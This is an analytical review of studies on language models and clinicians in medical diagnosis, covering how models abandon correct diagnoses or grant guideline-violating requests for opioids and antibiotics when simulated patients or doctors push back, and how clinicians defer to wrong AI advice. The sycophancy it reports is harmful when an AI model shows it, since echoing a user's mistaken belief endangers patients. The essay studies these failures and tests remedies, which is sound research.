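Other researchers have tested wrong suggestions from patients. These are less like a doctor's working diagnosis, and a model may weigh a doctor's opinion differently. But the tests include newer models and vary the error more cleanly.

*The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,391 cases. After the model gave its differential diagnosis, a simulated patient insisted for three turns on having a different condition, without adding new symptoms. The condition could be a close alternative to the correct diagnosis, an unrelated disease, a problem in an unrelated organ, or a disease the researchers had made up. In one conversation, Gemma 3 replaced its correct first diagnosis with the invented "Vorliera syndrome" within a single turn.

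The close alternatives matter most for doctors, whose mistakes are usually plausible. On average, the models adopted these alternatives as the leading diagnosis in 32.1% of conversations. The two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, did so in 10.7% and 15.7%, and they rarely accepted the invented disease (0% and 2.8%). Both appear far better than GPT-4o, but in the illustrative calculation even a 10% copying rate roughly tripled the share of agreements that were wrong.

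Of the two new models, GPT-5.6 Luna replaced its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of conversations when the patient pushed a close alternative, and Sonnet 5 did so in 29.5%. The replacement was often a third disease the patient hadn't suggested. Part of this is instability, since Luna also abandoned 19.5% of the diagnoses it had rated most certain when the patient only asked a neutral follow-up question. On the exam-style cases, each model's accuracy fell by about 12 points.

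When patients expressed doubt without naming a disease, the nine models changed their leading diagnosis in an average of 65% of conversations. A doctor who types "are you sure?" therefore learns very little from any change in the answer.

These results are a limited guide to the newest systems. Manoranjan and colleagues chose the free versions of the two most popular assistants and turned off their reasoning modes. The simulated patients also described their illnesses in clinical detail that few real patients could give, which makes their messages somewhat more like a doctor's.

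Patients can also skew their account of their symptoms. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang) simulated a patient who believed in a wrong diagnosis, emphasised the symptoms that fitted it and played down the rest. The doctor who left the swollen ankles out of his message did something similar, but here the contrary findings remained in the account. Across 1,273 exam questions, the accuracy of six older models fell by 7 to 39 percentage points. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell least and GPT-3.5 fell most, ending at 25%, the score for guessing among four options.

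Between 47% and 81% of the models' errors matched the patient's belief. Zuo and colleagues compare this with the one-third expected if errors were spread evenly across the three wrong options. That baseline is too low because they chose the most plausible wrong option as the patient's belief, and models would probably have favoured it anyway. The fall in accuracy is better evidence that the models echo the belief.

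Pressure can also change treatment without changing the diagnosis. In *SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), simulated patients pressed 19 models over ten exchanges for a scan, an antibiotic or an opioid that guidelines advised against. The models had the relevant guideline in their instructions. Some never agreed to the request, while six agreed in more than half of their encounters, including some that agreed every time. Newer and larger models were not consistently better at resisting, so a hospital can't infer resistance to pressure from a model's release date or exam scores.

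### What reduced the copying

Lopez and colleagues tried remedies that a hospital could apply without retraining a model, including more inference-time reasoning. With reasoning set to low or higher, GPT-5's loss from misleading input shrank from 10.4 points to between 1.7 and 4.4. Qwen3's loss fell from 11.7 points to 3.9 with more reasoning, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro showed no consistent difference. In GPT-5, reasoning also produced the resistance to correction seen in the arguments, so a doctor would be better protected from her own mistakes but would lose some ability to correct the model's.

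Another remedy was to ask the same question 20 times and keep only the next steps that appeared in more than half of the replies. Across the 21 variants, this cut the share of potentially fatal steps that got through from 32.1% to 5.3%, and the share of moderately harmful steps from 54.6% to 23.0%. In ten variants, no potentially fatal steps got through. With GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, about 30% still did, because these models repeated the dangerous advice in most of their replies.

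The improvement is smaller than it looks because the unfiltered figure counts any step that appeared even once in 20 replies, and no doctor reads 20 replies. A step that appears in one of 20 replies has a 5% chance of reaching a doctor who asks once. A step that appears in 12 of 20 has a 60% chance without the filter and is certain to appear with it. A fair test would compare the filtered list with a single ordinary reply. The filter also removed 20.5% of the experts' useful steps, a more serious loss if one of them was the test that would have settled the diagnosis.

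The simplest remedy was to tell the model that the clinician was unsure. Lopez and colleagues put a short statement before the clinician's list. It began "I am not confident in my diagnostic reasoning for this case" and asked for an unbiased analysis. In another version, the system prompt (standing instructions that users don't normally see) described the clinician as inexperienced and prone to error. They tested both versions, separately and combined, on GPT-5 without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash.

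For GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all three versions recovered the correct diagnoses that misleading input had pushed off the list. Sonnet 4.5 with the statement of uncertainty did slightly better after misleading input (73.0%) than on the case alone (70.5%). None of the versions reduced the benefit of expert input, so software could add the statement to every message without working out which doctors are mistaken. Doctors who have anchored on a diagnosis usually don't feel unsure, so they would have no reason to write the statement themselves.

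GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash ranked the correct diagnosis first only slightly more often, or no more often, with the prompts. Across the three models, prompting reduced the share of mildly harmful steps repeated in at least one run from 53.1% to 20.7%, but it reduced the share of potentially fatal steps only from 29.6% to 23.5%. With one of the prompts, GPT-5 repeated more of the potentially fatal steps.

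The sample prompt that Lopez and colleagues published for misleading input with the added statement contains pernicious anemia and the correct tests, so it isn't misleading. This is probably an error in the table, because if the models had received the right answer, inclusion should have risen towards the 90% that Sonnet 4.5 reached with expert input, but it was only 73%. The harm results depend on the models having received the harmful steps, though, so someone should check the released code.

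Prompting helped much less in the study by Zuo and colleagues than in the one by Lopez and colleagues. Telling models to consider all relevant medical aspects raised accuracy by 2.5 to 5.5 points, and telling them to separate facts from opinions made four of the six models worse. The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because Zuo and colleagues required a single answer. That is closer to asking which diagnosis ranks first, where the prompts of Lopez and colleagues also helped least.

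Zuo and colleagues had more success when they passed the finished conversation to a second model, o1-mini, which reasons before answering, and let it make the diagnosis. Accuracy with biased patients rose by 10 to 39 points for five of the six models and fell by one point for GPT-4o. Some of that gain came from using a stronger model, since accuracy with unbiased patients rose too.

The patient's bias also had some effect on the second model. When o1-mini questioned the biased patients itself, it was right 85.1% of the time, compared with 63.7% to 75.5% when it read conversations that other models had conducted with them. With unbiased patients, relying on another model's conversation lowered its accuracy by only 2 to 9 percentage points. A reasoning model given a doctor's one-sided summary is in a similar position.

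## What do clinicians do when the AI agrees with their mistake?

An AI that repeats a doctor's mistake does harm only if the doctor would otherwise have corrected it, or at least been less sure of it. In the few studies that recorded clinicians' first answers, the great majority of those who were wrong kept their answer after the AI agreed with it. Hardly any researchers have measured how many would have changed their answer without the AI.

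### Ear infections

Rosenbacke asked eleven physicians at three Swedish hospitals to judge which of ten young children would have recurrent ear infections, meaning four or more by the end of a year-long vaccine trial. The trial had already ended, so he knew the outcomes. The physicians saw seven facts about each child, such as family history, number of siblings and whether the parents smoked. They ranked these facts by importance and judged each child unaided. Then they saw an AI's prediction and could change their answers. Finally, they saw how much weight the AI gave each fact and could change their answers again. The physicians made 110 judgments in each round and explained their thinking aloud as they went.

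Rosenbacke set up the AI to be wrong about four of the ten children, but told the physicians that it met national guidelines. On their own, the physicians got 24 of their 44 judgments about these four children wrong. The only possible answers were yes and no, so the AI agreed with all 24 mistakes. No physician changed any of them after seeing the AI's answers, and one physician corrected one mistake after seeing its weights. Another told Rosenbacke, "I don't change where I'm already correct".

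He claims that false confirmations made up two-thirds of all errors, but only about half of the errors were mistakes that the physicians made themselves and the AI then confirmed. By the last round the physicians were wrong in 47 of the 110 judgments, and he counts 29 of these (62%) as false confirmations. In six of the 29, though, the physician had started out right, switched to the AI's wrong answer in the second round and kept it in the third, which leaves 23.

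The share of final errors that the AI had confirmed also depends on how often the AI is wrong. The AI in Rosenbacke's study was wrong 40% of the time. In the melanoma readings that Wies and colleagues analysed, the AI was wrong about 20% of the time, and 131 of the 413 final errors (32%) were mistakes it had confirmed.

A bigger problem is that no physician took a second look without the AI. The physicians reconsidered each child with no new facts and little reason to think a second look would help. On their own they were right only half the time, while answering yes for every child would have been right 70% of the time. Nine of the 24 mistakes the AI confirmed concerned the same child. With eleven physicians and four misjudged children, choosing one case differently could have changed the result considerably.

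The physicians also kept 22 of 31 wrong answers when they first saw a correct AI prediction that contradicted them. If they kept most wrong answers despite correct advice, they would probably have kept nearly all of them on a second look with no advice. So the AI's agreement may explain very little of why, in the second round, they corrected none of the 24 wrong answers it agreed with.

### How often clinicians changed their minds

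The melanoma study had more readings and a longer gap between them. Its 109 clinicians saw each lesion again at least two weeks after their first diagnosis, this time with the AI's answer and an explanation. The table compares their changes of mind with those of Rosenbacke's physicians in the second round, when those physicians saw only the AI's prediction.

| First answer and AI's answer | Ear infections: answers changed | Melanoma: answers changed |
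|---|---|---|
| Clinician wrong, AI agrees | 0 of 24 | 19 of 150 (13%) |
| Clinician right, AI agrees | 0 of 35 | 58 of 853 (7%) |
| Clinician wrong, AI disagrees | 9 of 31 (29%) | 199 of 359 (55%) |
| Clinician right, AI disagrees | 6 of 20 (30%) | 64 of 146 (44%) |

Some of the melanoma clinicians corrected mistakes that the AI had confirmed. The two-week gap between answers is probably part of the reason, because people who have forgotten their first answer sometimes give a different one. The clinicians also abandoned some correct diagnoses that the AI had confirmed, though about half as often. They may have changed the wrong ones more often because those lesions were harder to judge. Skill made no visible difference to how often they changed a confirmed mistake. The 15 most accurate clinicians changed 1 of their 13, and the 20 least accurate changed 4 of 41.

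In other reader studies, clinicians also rarely corrected a mistake that the AI shared, and they sometimes abandoned a diagnosis that it supported. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made 1,300 assessments of ear images and corrected 384 errors after seeing the AI's advice. In 379 of those corrections they switched to the AI's answer, so at most five can have involved a mistake that the AI shared. They also abandoned 46 correct diagnoses, 33 of which matched the AI's. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of Barrett's esophagus (a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer), examiners corrected a wrong answer despite incorrect AI advice in only 5 of about 1,030 decisions.

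Victor Rosenbacke's bachelor's thesis in economics at Lund University, *Why Better Information Does Not Ensure Better Decisions* (2026), presents this pattern as a general rule. (He is not the Rikard Rosenbacke of the ear-infection study.) He analysed 4,905 dermatologist decisions and concludes that disagreement with the AI prompted clinicians to revise, whether or not the AI was right, and that they rarely revised when it agreed. The melanoma counts fit this conclusion, as clinicians changed 52% of the answers that the AI contradicted and 8% of those it confirmed.

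The undergraduate thesis hasn't been through a journal's peer review. Its three conditions (no AI, AI, and AI with explanations) are the same as those of the melanoma study, so the two may share data and the thesis may add little independent evidence. When the AI agreed with the melanoma clinicians, they were right 85% of the time, so a sensible clinician would seldom revise such an answer. Rare revision would be a fault only if clinicians overlooked signs that a particular answer was wrong.

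### Estimating tumour cells

Rosbach and colleagues studied a judgment with many possible answers, the percentage of cells in a tissue sample that are tumour cells. Pathologists estimate this percentage because genetic tests need enough tumour DNA to work. If the estimate is too high, the laboratory may test a sample with too little tumour DNA and get a false negative.

Twenty-eight participants, 25 of them pathologists, estimated these percentages alone and again with an AI. More than half of the participants had over 15 years of experience. The AI was a working cell-detection program trained on breast cancer images. It was highly accurate on about half of the study's images and made large errors on many of the others, so the researchers didn't need to plant errors. The program displayed its estimate, coloured dots on the cells it had detected, and an example of each cell type.

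To look for confirmation bias, Rosbach and colleagues used regression, a method for estimating how one quantity changes with another. They kept only the 216 cases in which the final estimate was more than five percentage points off and the first estimate, the AI's estimate and the final estimate all erred in the same direction. They then related two gaps, one between the AI and the first estimate and one between the AI and the final estimate. The coefficient was 0.61. If a pathologist started 10 points from the AI, she ended about 6 points from it on average. (The paper gives one of the gaps with its sign reversed. Taken literally, its definition would mean that pathologists overshot the AI's estimate.)

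Rosbach and colleagues read this as evidence that pathologists accept wrong advice more readily when it resembles their own mistake, but the coefficient mostly measures how far the pathologists moved towards the AI's estimates. A pathologist who ignored the AI and repeated all her first estimates would have a coefficient of 1, the strongest possible link, though the AI had no effect on her, while one who always copied the AI would have a coefficient of 0. The result of 0.61 means the pathologists moved about 39% of the way towards the AI's estimate, which they could have done whether it was close to their own or far from it.

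The link also appeared when the final estimate was accurate. In the paper's appendix, the coefficient was 0.52 for estimates within five points of the truth, 0.64 for moderate errors and 0.49 for severe ones.

Rosbach and colleagues recognised that a fixed weight on advice could produce their first result, so they ran a second analysis. They took cases in which the first and final estimates were both wrong and split them by whether the AI's estimate was within 15 points of the first. When it was (78 cases), the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.60 in the final estimate and the first estimate had 0.25. When it was not (139 cases), the weights were 0.43 and 0.47. In this analysis, the AI does seem to count for more when it agrees.

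The evidence for that difference is weak, though. The plausible range for the 0.60 is about 0.27 to 0.93, which easily includes 0.43. Such imprecision is hard to avoid, because when two numbers are close together, it is hard to determine by regression which one the final estimate followed. The groups also differ in more than closeness, since the close group included only cases in which the AI was wrong in the same direction as the pathologist, while the other group included cases in which the AI was right.

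A regression would give the AI's estimates some weight even if no pathologist had seen them, because both the AI's estimates and a pathologist's second estimates tend to be higher for images with more tumour cells. A second round of estimates without the AI would have shown how much of that weight came from the advice, but the pathologists estimated each image only once without it.

The confidence ratings are more worrying, because pathologists were more confident than usual in errors that the AI roughly shared. On a scale from 1 to 5, their confidence averaged 3.87 when they were wrong and the AI was close to their first estimate, compared with 3.24 when they were wrong and the AI was further away, and 3.64 across all estimates made with the AI.

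Those figures, however, compare different cases read with the AI, so they don't show that anyone's confidence rose. The paper doesn't report how confident the same pathologists were about the same images when they worked alone. An image that looks easy but isn't could mislead both the pathologist and the AI, and the pathologist would have been confident even without the AI.

### Why time pressure seemed to help

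In each round, the pathologists judged half of the images under a ten-second countdown. The image blurred after 7.5 seconds, but they could still enter an estimate after time ran out. The coefficient for confirmation bias was 0.65 without the countdown and 0.56 with it. Rosbach and colleagues had expected the countdown to strengthen the bias, since people in a hurry tend to fall back on what they already believe.

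The coefficient's fall from 0.65 to 0.56 under time pressure means that the pathologists moved further towards the AI, about 44% of the way instead of 35%. A separate measure of reliance on the AI also rose under time pressure, from 0.49 to 0.55 across all images. The two results probably reflect the same behaviour. When hurried, the pathologists gave their own first judgment less weight and the AI more, which would help them when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong.

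Rosbach and colleagues similarly suggest that automation bias may have overshadowed confirmation bias. They didn't test whether the gap between 0.65 and 0.56 could be due to chance, and given the margins of error it may be. A countdown on each image is also a poor imitation of a working day, when the pressure comes from the number of samples waiting.

### The blind spot in weight of advice

The usual measure of how much people use advice is the weight of advice. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, who use the same experiment to study anchoring on the AI's estimates, define it as

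weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first).

If a pathologist first estimates 40%, the AI suggests 60%, and she settles on 50%, she has moved 10 of the 20 points towards the advice, so its weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. People typically move about 30% of the way towards advice. In one study, general practitioners who estimated cancer risk with an AI moved about 54% of the way on average.

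If the AI's estimate is also 40%, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined. The standard measure of influence therefore can't be calculated when the advice exactly matches the first judgment, which is the clearest case of confirmation. Near-agreement is also a problem, because dividing by a very small number produces extreme values.

In their 2025 study, Rosbach and colleagues used a variant that divides the distance between the first and final estimates by the sum of that distance and the distance between the final estimate and the advice. The result always falls between 0 and 1 when it is defined. The next table applies both measures to an invented case in which 25% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, the pathologist first estimates 40% and the AI estimates 42%.

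| Final estimate | What the pathologist did | Weight of advice | Variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | kept her first estimate | 0 | 0 |
| 41% | moved one point towards the AI | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 42% | adopted the AI's estimate | 1 | 1 |
| 25% | rejected both and found the right answer | −7.5 | 0.47 |

The variant gives almost the same score to the pathologist who rejected the AI's false confirmation and the one who moved a single point towards the AI. The ordinary weight of advice does distinguish them, but researchers often replace negative values with 0, which gives the first pathologist the same score as someone who kept her original estimate. If the AI had said exactly 40%, the variant would be undefined for a pathologist who kept her estimate and exactly 0.5 for one who changed it by any amount.

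Rosbach and colleagues report that the AI's average influence score was 0.55 when the AI was close to a wrong first estimate and 0.49 when it was further away. This small rise is poor evidence that agreement made the AI more influential. Two estimates by the same person, two weeks apart, will differ a little even without advice, and when the AI is only a few points from the first estimate, that difference can push the score almost anywhere.

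The problem is simpler for yes-or-no diagnoses, because a clinician can't move towards an answer she already holds. The AI's agreement could still stop her from looking for more information, but these clinicians had no more to find beyond the seven facts or the images.

### Accepting advice one already agrees with

Studies that ask clinicians whether they would accept the AI's advice have a similar difficulty. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) gave psychologists an AI's triage recommendations on what kind of care a patient should get and how soon. According to Rosbach and colleagues, the psychologists said they were more likely to accept recommendations that matched their own judgment, and those who rated their own expertise highly were more sceptical of recommendations that differed.

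A psychologist who accepts a recommendation that matches a decision she had already made hasn't necessarily been influenced by it, since she might have done the same anyway. Discounting conflicting advice has clearer consequences, because the clinician misses some of the corrections that a good AI could provide.

Wysocki and colleagues (2023) studied decisions about whether to admit or discharge cancer patients with COVID-19. According to a summary of the study, participants used the AI's explanations to justify their initial decisions but kept those decisions when the explanations contradicted them. This could be confirmation bias, or the participants could have had good reasons that the AI's explanations didn't address. Telling the two apart would require knowing how many of the wrong decisions participants would have reversed without the AI.

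### Would they have corrected it alone?

Clinicians look for confirmation even without an AI's help. In a study by Mendel and colleagues, described by Rosbach and colleagues, 13% of psychiatrists searched for information in a way that favoured their first diagnosis, and these psychiatrists were more likely to reach a wrong diagnosis. An AI that agrees with such a psychiatrist may narrow the search further, but it would not be the only cause of the bias.

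*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* comes closest to a proper comparison. Physicians interviewed simulated patients with or without an AI's diagnostic suggestions. In the consultations without them, the AI still produced a suggestion that the physician never saw, so the researchers could count how often physicians made the same mistake as the AI without being influenced by it.

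When the AI's suggestion was wrong but hidden from physicians, they made the same mistake in 19 of 47 consultations (40%). When they could see the wrong suggestion, they made the same mistake in 29 of 51 (57%). On these figures, about seven in ten of the shared mistakes made with the suggestion visible would have happened even if it had been hidden. The difference could also be due to chance (P = 0.09), and the effect of showing the suggestion could plausibly range from slightly lower odds of a shared mistake to a fivefold increase.

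Even this comparison doesn't isolate false confirmation, because it counts the diagnoses physicians submitted, not the ones they held before the suggestion appeared. Some of the extra mistakes probably came from physicians who abandoned a correct diagnosis, and others from physicians who would have abandoned a wrong one if the AI hadn't agreed with it.

The AI's agreement could also discourage second thoughts and still do more good than harm. Suppose, using invented percentages, that on a second look without the AI the melanoma clinicians would have changed 24% of the 150 wrong diagnoses it agreed with (36) and 12% of the 853 correct ones (about 102). They actually changed 19 and 58 after the AI agreed, so its agreement would have preserved 17 mistakes but also about 44 correct diagnoses.

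That balance depends on the AI usually being right when it agrees. In Rosenbacke's study, it agreed with 35 right answers and 24 wrong ones. If its agreement had preserved answers at the same rates, it would have kept doctors from changing about two right answers and three wrong ones. The raw count also treats all mistakes as equal. A melanoma that a doctor leaves in place because the AI agreed it was a mole can kill the patient, whereas an unnecessary removal usually means a small operation and a scar.

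Clinicians may also misjudge how strongly the AI's agreement supports their diagnosis. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that professional radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as statistically independent of their own information. Underweighting the predictions would make a radiologist gain too little confidence from the AI's agreement, while treating them as independent would make her gain too much, because the same image can mislead both her and the AI.

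Rosbach and colleagues also cite a non-medical experiment in which people agreed more with an AI that made human-like errors than with an equally accurate AI that made other kinds. If clinicians share that preference, they will tend to favour assistants that make the same mistakes they do, and these assistants are more likely to agree with a wrong diagnosis.

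## What happens when the AI's advice is wrong, and do training and warnings help?

Researchers can easily make an AI's advice wrong, but they can't easily arrange for a doctor to make the same mistake. They plant errors in the advice shown to some doctors and compare their diagnoses with those of doctors who got sound advice. Doctors do much worse with the planted errors, even after training in how to judge a language model's answers. Warnings attached to the advice seem to help somewhat. But most of the drop in accuracy probably comes from doctors who followed the AI away from a right answer or got no useful help from it, and little of it can come from doctors whose mistakes the AI confirmed.

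### Errors in half of the advice

Qazi, Ali and colleagues ran such a trial in Pakistan between 20 June and 15 August 2025 and reported it in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to judge the answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to work through six vignettes, in person or by video. They could use their usual reference sources and, if they wished, read a recommendation from GPT-4o.

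Half of the physicians, chosen at random, could read GPT-4o's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six vignettes. Without knowing which group each answer came from, three physicians scored the answers on the differential diagnosis, the evidence cited for and against it, and the proposed next steps.

| | Sound advice on all six vignettes | Planted errors on three of six | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
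|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

About 70% of the physicians in each group consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research. The errors could not have misled the other 30%, so the averages probably understate how much the planted errors affected the doctors who read them.

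The planted errors may have lowered reasoning scores by roughly 28 points on the three vignettes that contained them. This assumes that the scores average all six vignettes and that the two groups did equally well on the three where both had sound advice, so that the whole 14-point gap comes from the other three. If only the 70% who consulted GPT-4o contributed to the gap, it was about 40 points among them. Scores also varied more with the planted errors (standard deviation 30.5 points) than without them (19.7), as one would expect if doctors did well on some vignettes and badly on others.

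### Misled, or just not helped

These results don't show that the AI's errors made doctors worse than they would have been on their own. *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (Qazi, 2026), a talk summary, describes the 14-point gap as a drop "relative to unassisted physicians", but the trial had no unassisted group. The comparison group could read GPT-4o's unaltered advice, so the gap combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice.

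Losing good advice could lower diagnostic accuracy substantially. In the same summary, Qazi reports a gain of 27.5 points in diagnostic accuracy from another trial and credits it to AI-literacy training. That trial seems to be *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*. All 60 of its physicians had been trained, so the groups presumably differed in access to a model rather than in training.

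Suppose sound advice adds 27.5 points to a trained doctor's score on a vignette. A doctor who gets sound advice on three vignettes and ignores the planted errors on the other three would average 13.75 points less than a doctor who gets sound advice on all six. That is almost exactly the gap in the 2025 trial, even though the errors in this scenario misled nobody. The match is probably a coincidence, since the two trials may have differed in their cases and scoring. Still, ruling out this scenario would have required a third group without AI.

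Studies that did measure unaided performance suggest that at least part of the harm is real. In the melanoma readings, clinicians abandoned 44% of their correct first diagnoses when the AI gave a wrong one. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below the level without AI. (According to the review, correct recommendations multiplied the probability of an accurate decision by ten. The figure is more likely to refer to the odds, because a probability that starts above 10% can't rise tenfold.)

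### Did the training protect anyone?

Every participant in the 2025 trial had been trained, so it isn't evidence that training doesn't work, though it is sometimes cited as such. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, notes that training did not prevent the effect in this group, but that the trial doesn't show how large the effect would have been in doctors without training. Untrained doctors might have shown a much larger effect.

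To test whether the course protects doctors from flawed advice, researchers would need to randomize them twice, first to the course or no course and then to sound or flawed advice. It does if the planted errors lower diagnostic accuracy less among trained doctors than among untrained ones. The trial would also have to report how often each group opened the advice, because learning to write good prompts may convince doctors that the answers are worth reading, and they would then see more of both the sound and the flawed advice.

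Some medical schools have begun to teach students about this problem. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then worked with a chatbot built into a web application. Sánchez would like students to practice, in courses, forming a differential diagnosis before consulting the system and explicitly checking disagreements, but he adds that nobody has evaluated how these proposals affect diagnosis.

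General training can teach a doctor that a model is wrong, say, one time in ten, but she still won't know whether a particular answer is wrong. If the answer is fluent and plausible, the quickest way to find out may be to work through the whole case herself. An accurate warning about that answer would be more useful than general training.

### A traffic light for each recommendation

The same team tested a warning of that kind. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians with AI training six vignettes with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which they could again open or ignore. This time, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors for both groups. Only one group got a nudge, a change in how information is presented that steers people without limiting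 their choices.

The nudge had two parts. The first was a line at the top of the advice panel giving ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test questions. The researchers call it an anchoring cue because they wanted doctors to start from a realistic idea of how often the model is right. The second was a numerical rating of the recommendation and a coloured light, both specific to the case.

According to the trial's entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, a registry site, the rating came from three other models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average set the colour of the light. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only if all three models reported 100% confidence. Standard safety warnings stayed on the screen even when the light was green.

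The primary outcome was a reasoning score much like the one in the 2025 trial, with separate credit for the final diagnosis. Qazi and colleagues report that physicians who received the nudge scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is fairly good evidence that the nudge helped, but the benefit could be anywhere from trivial to substantial.

That figure covers all six vignettes. The registry entry lists the main objective as better performance on the vignettes with flawed advice, but the trial's abstract doesn't report results for flawed and sound advice separately. This matters because a warning that makes doctors suspicious of everything would help them with flawed recommendations and hurt them with sound ones. In a trial where half the advice is wrong, the help would outweigh the harm.

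The table shows three invented ways of splitting the 7.6 points and what each would mean in a clinic where one recommendation in ten is wrong.

| Effect on vignettes with sound advice | Effect on vignettes with flawed advice | Average in the trial | Average if one recommendation in ten is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 points | +20.2 points | +7.6 | −2.5 |
| none | +15.2 points | +7.6 | +1.5 |
| +5 points | +10.2 points | +7.6 | +5.5 |

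All three rows fit the published result, and in the first the nudge would do more harm than good in practice. The last row is also plausible, because a doctor who sees a high rating may accept sound advice she would otherwise have rejected. In the studies that recorded first answers, clinicians often kept a wrong diagnosis when the AI correctly contradicted it. The registry entry lists the effect under each colour as a secondary question, so the data to show which row is right should exist.

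It is also unclear how well the light would work outside the trial, because the researchers planted the errors themselves. They made a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation worse, then used GPT-5.1 as one of the three models that rated it. A model has a decent chance of detecting a mistake it would not have made, but the mistakes that reach doctors in ordinary use are ones the model did make, and it may well rate them highly. Models from other companies would help only to the extent that their errors are different. How informative an AI's agreement is to a doctor likewise depends on how independent their errors are.

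A one-sided summary like the one in the invented pneumonia case would mislead all three raters at once. In that case, they would probably have been confident in "pneumonia", and the doctor would have received a reassuring light along with his wrong diagnosis. This problem could not arise in the trial, because its physicians all read the same prepared vignettes.

The trial also cannot separate the effects of the two parts of the nudge. I suspect most of the benefit came from the light, because a doctor can't tell from a general accuracy figure which three recommendations are wrong. Only a trial with a separate group for each part could confirm this.

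### Mammograms with wrong suggestions

Image-reading studies had found larger effects before language models reached the clinic. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The suggestions were BI-RADS categories, the standard grades for how suspicious a mammogram looks.

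The researchers prepared the suggestions without using an AI. They made the suggestions for the first ten mammograms correct so that the radiologists would come to trust the system. Twelve of the suggestions for the other 40 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly, as Sánchez reports it.

| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong | Difference |
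|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

The most experienced radiologists were less than three percentage points more accurate than the least experienced when the AI's suggestion was right, but more than 25 points more accurate when it was wrong. A hospital that checked its radiologists only on cases the AI got right would not learn which of them could catch its errors. A senior reader is also a weak safeguard, because more than half of the very experienced radiologists' ratings were wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

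These numbers are too high to be estimates for everyday screening. As Sánchez points out, an error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in clinical use, and the readings had no consequences for any patient. If one suggestion in twenty were wrong, the inexperienced radiologists would lose about three points on average. As in the 2025 trial in Pakistan, the falls also combine the harm from wrong suggestions with the loss of help from correct ones, because the radiologists never read without a suggestion.

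Doctors also defer this way to human experts. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, which Sánchez summarises, physicians received the same wrong advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount. Warning doctors that a recommendation comes from an AI would therefore probably not be enough to protect them.

According to the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch suggested reducing the problem by showing users the probability of each output, teaching them how the system reasons, and making sure they feel accountable for their own decisions. The numerical rating in the nudge trial resembles the first suggestion, although it came from other models, not the system that gave the advice.

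### Right first estimates that wrong advice overturned

In a pathology experiment, Rosbach and colleagues (2026) could distinguish deference to AI from ordinary error more clearly, because the 28 participants had estimated the same tumour-cell percentages without AI two weeks earlier. They counted how often participants whose first estimate was right gave a wrong one after seeing wrong AI advice. An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that direct DNA sequencing requires.

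Participants crossed the 25% line in the AI's direction in 67 of the 560 estimates they made with the AI. Correct advice turned a wrong estimate into a right one in 29 of these cases, and wrong advice turned a right estimate into a wrong one in the other 38. Those 38 are 7% of all the estimates made with the AI, and Rosbach and colleagues note that an older review of other medical fields found rates of 6% to 11%.

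The 7% is a share of all 560 estimates, including those where the AI was right or the participant had started out wrong. In those cases, wrong advice had no right answer to overturn, so the figure doesn't show that the experts resisted bad advice 93% of the time. The same calculation gives equally small figures for the ear-infection and melanoma studies, but those figures look quite different when only cases where the clinician was right and the AI wrong are counted.

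| Study | Overturned, as a share of all answers | Overturned, as a share of cases where the clinician was right and the AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ear infections, after the AI's prediction | 6 of 110 (5%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Melanoma | 64 of 1,508 (4%) | 64 of 146 (44%) |
| Tumour cells | 38 of 560 (7%) | not reported |

The figure in the last column is the one that would matter to a patient if the AI were wrong about her. The figure in the middle column depends mostly on how often the AI is wrong, so a hospital could lower it by buying a more accurate AI, even if its doctors became no more vigilant.

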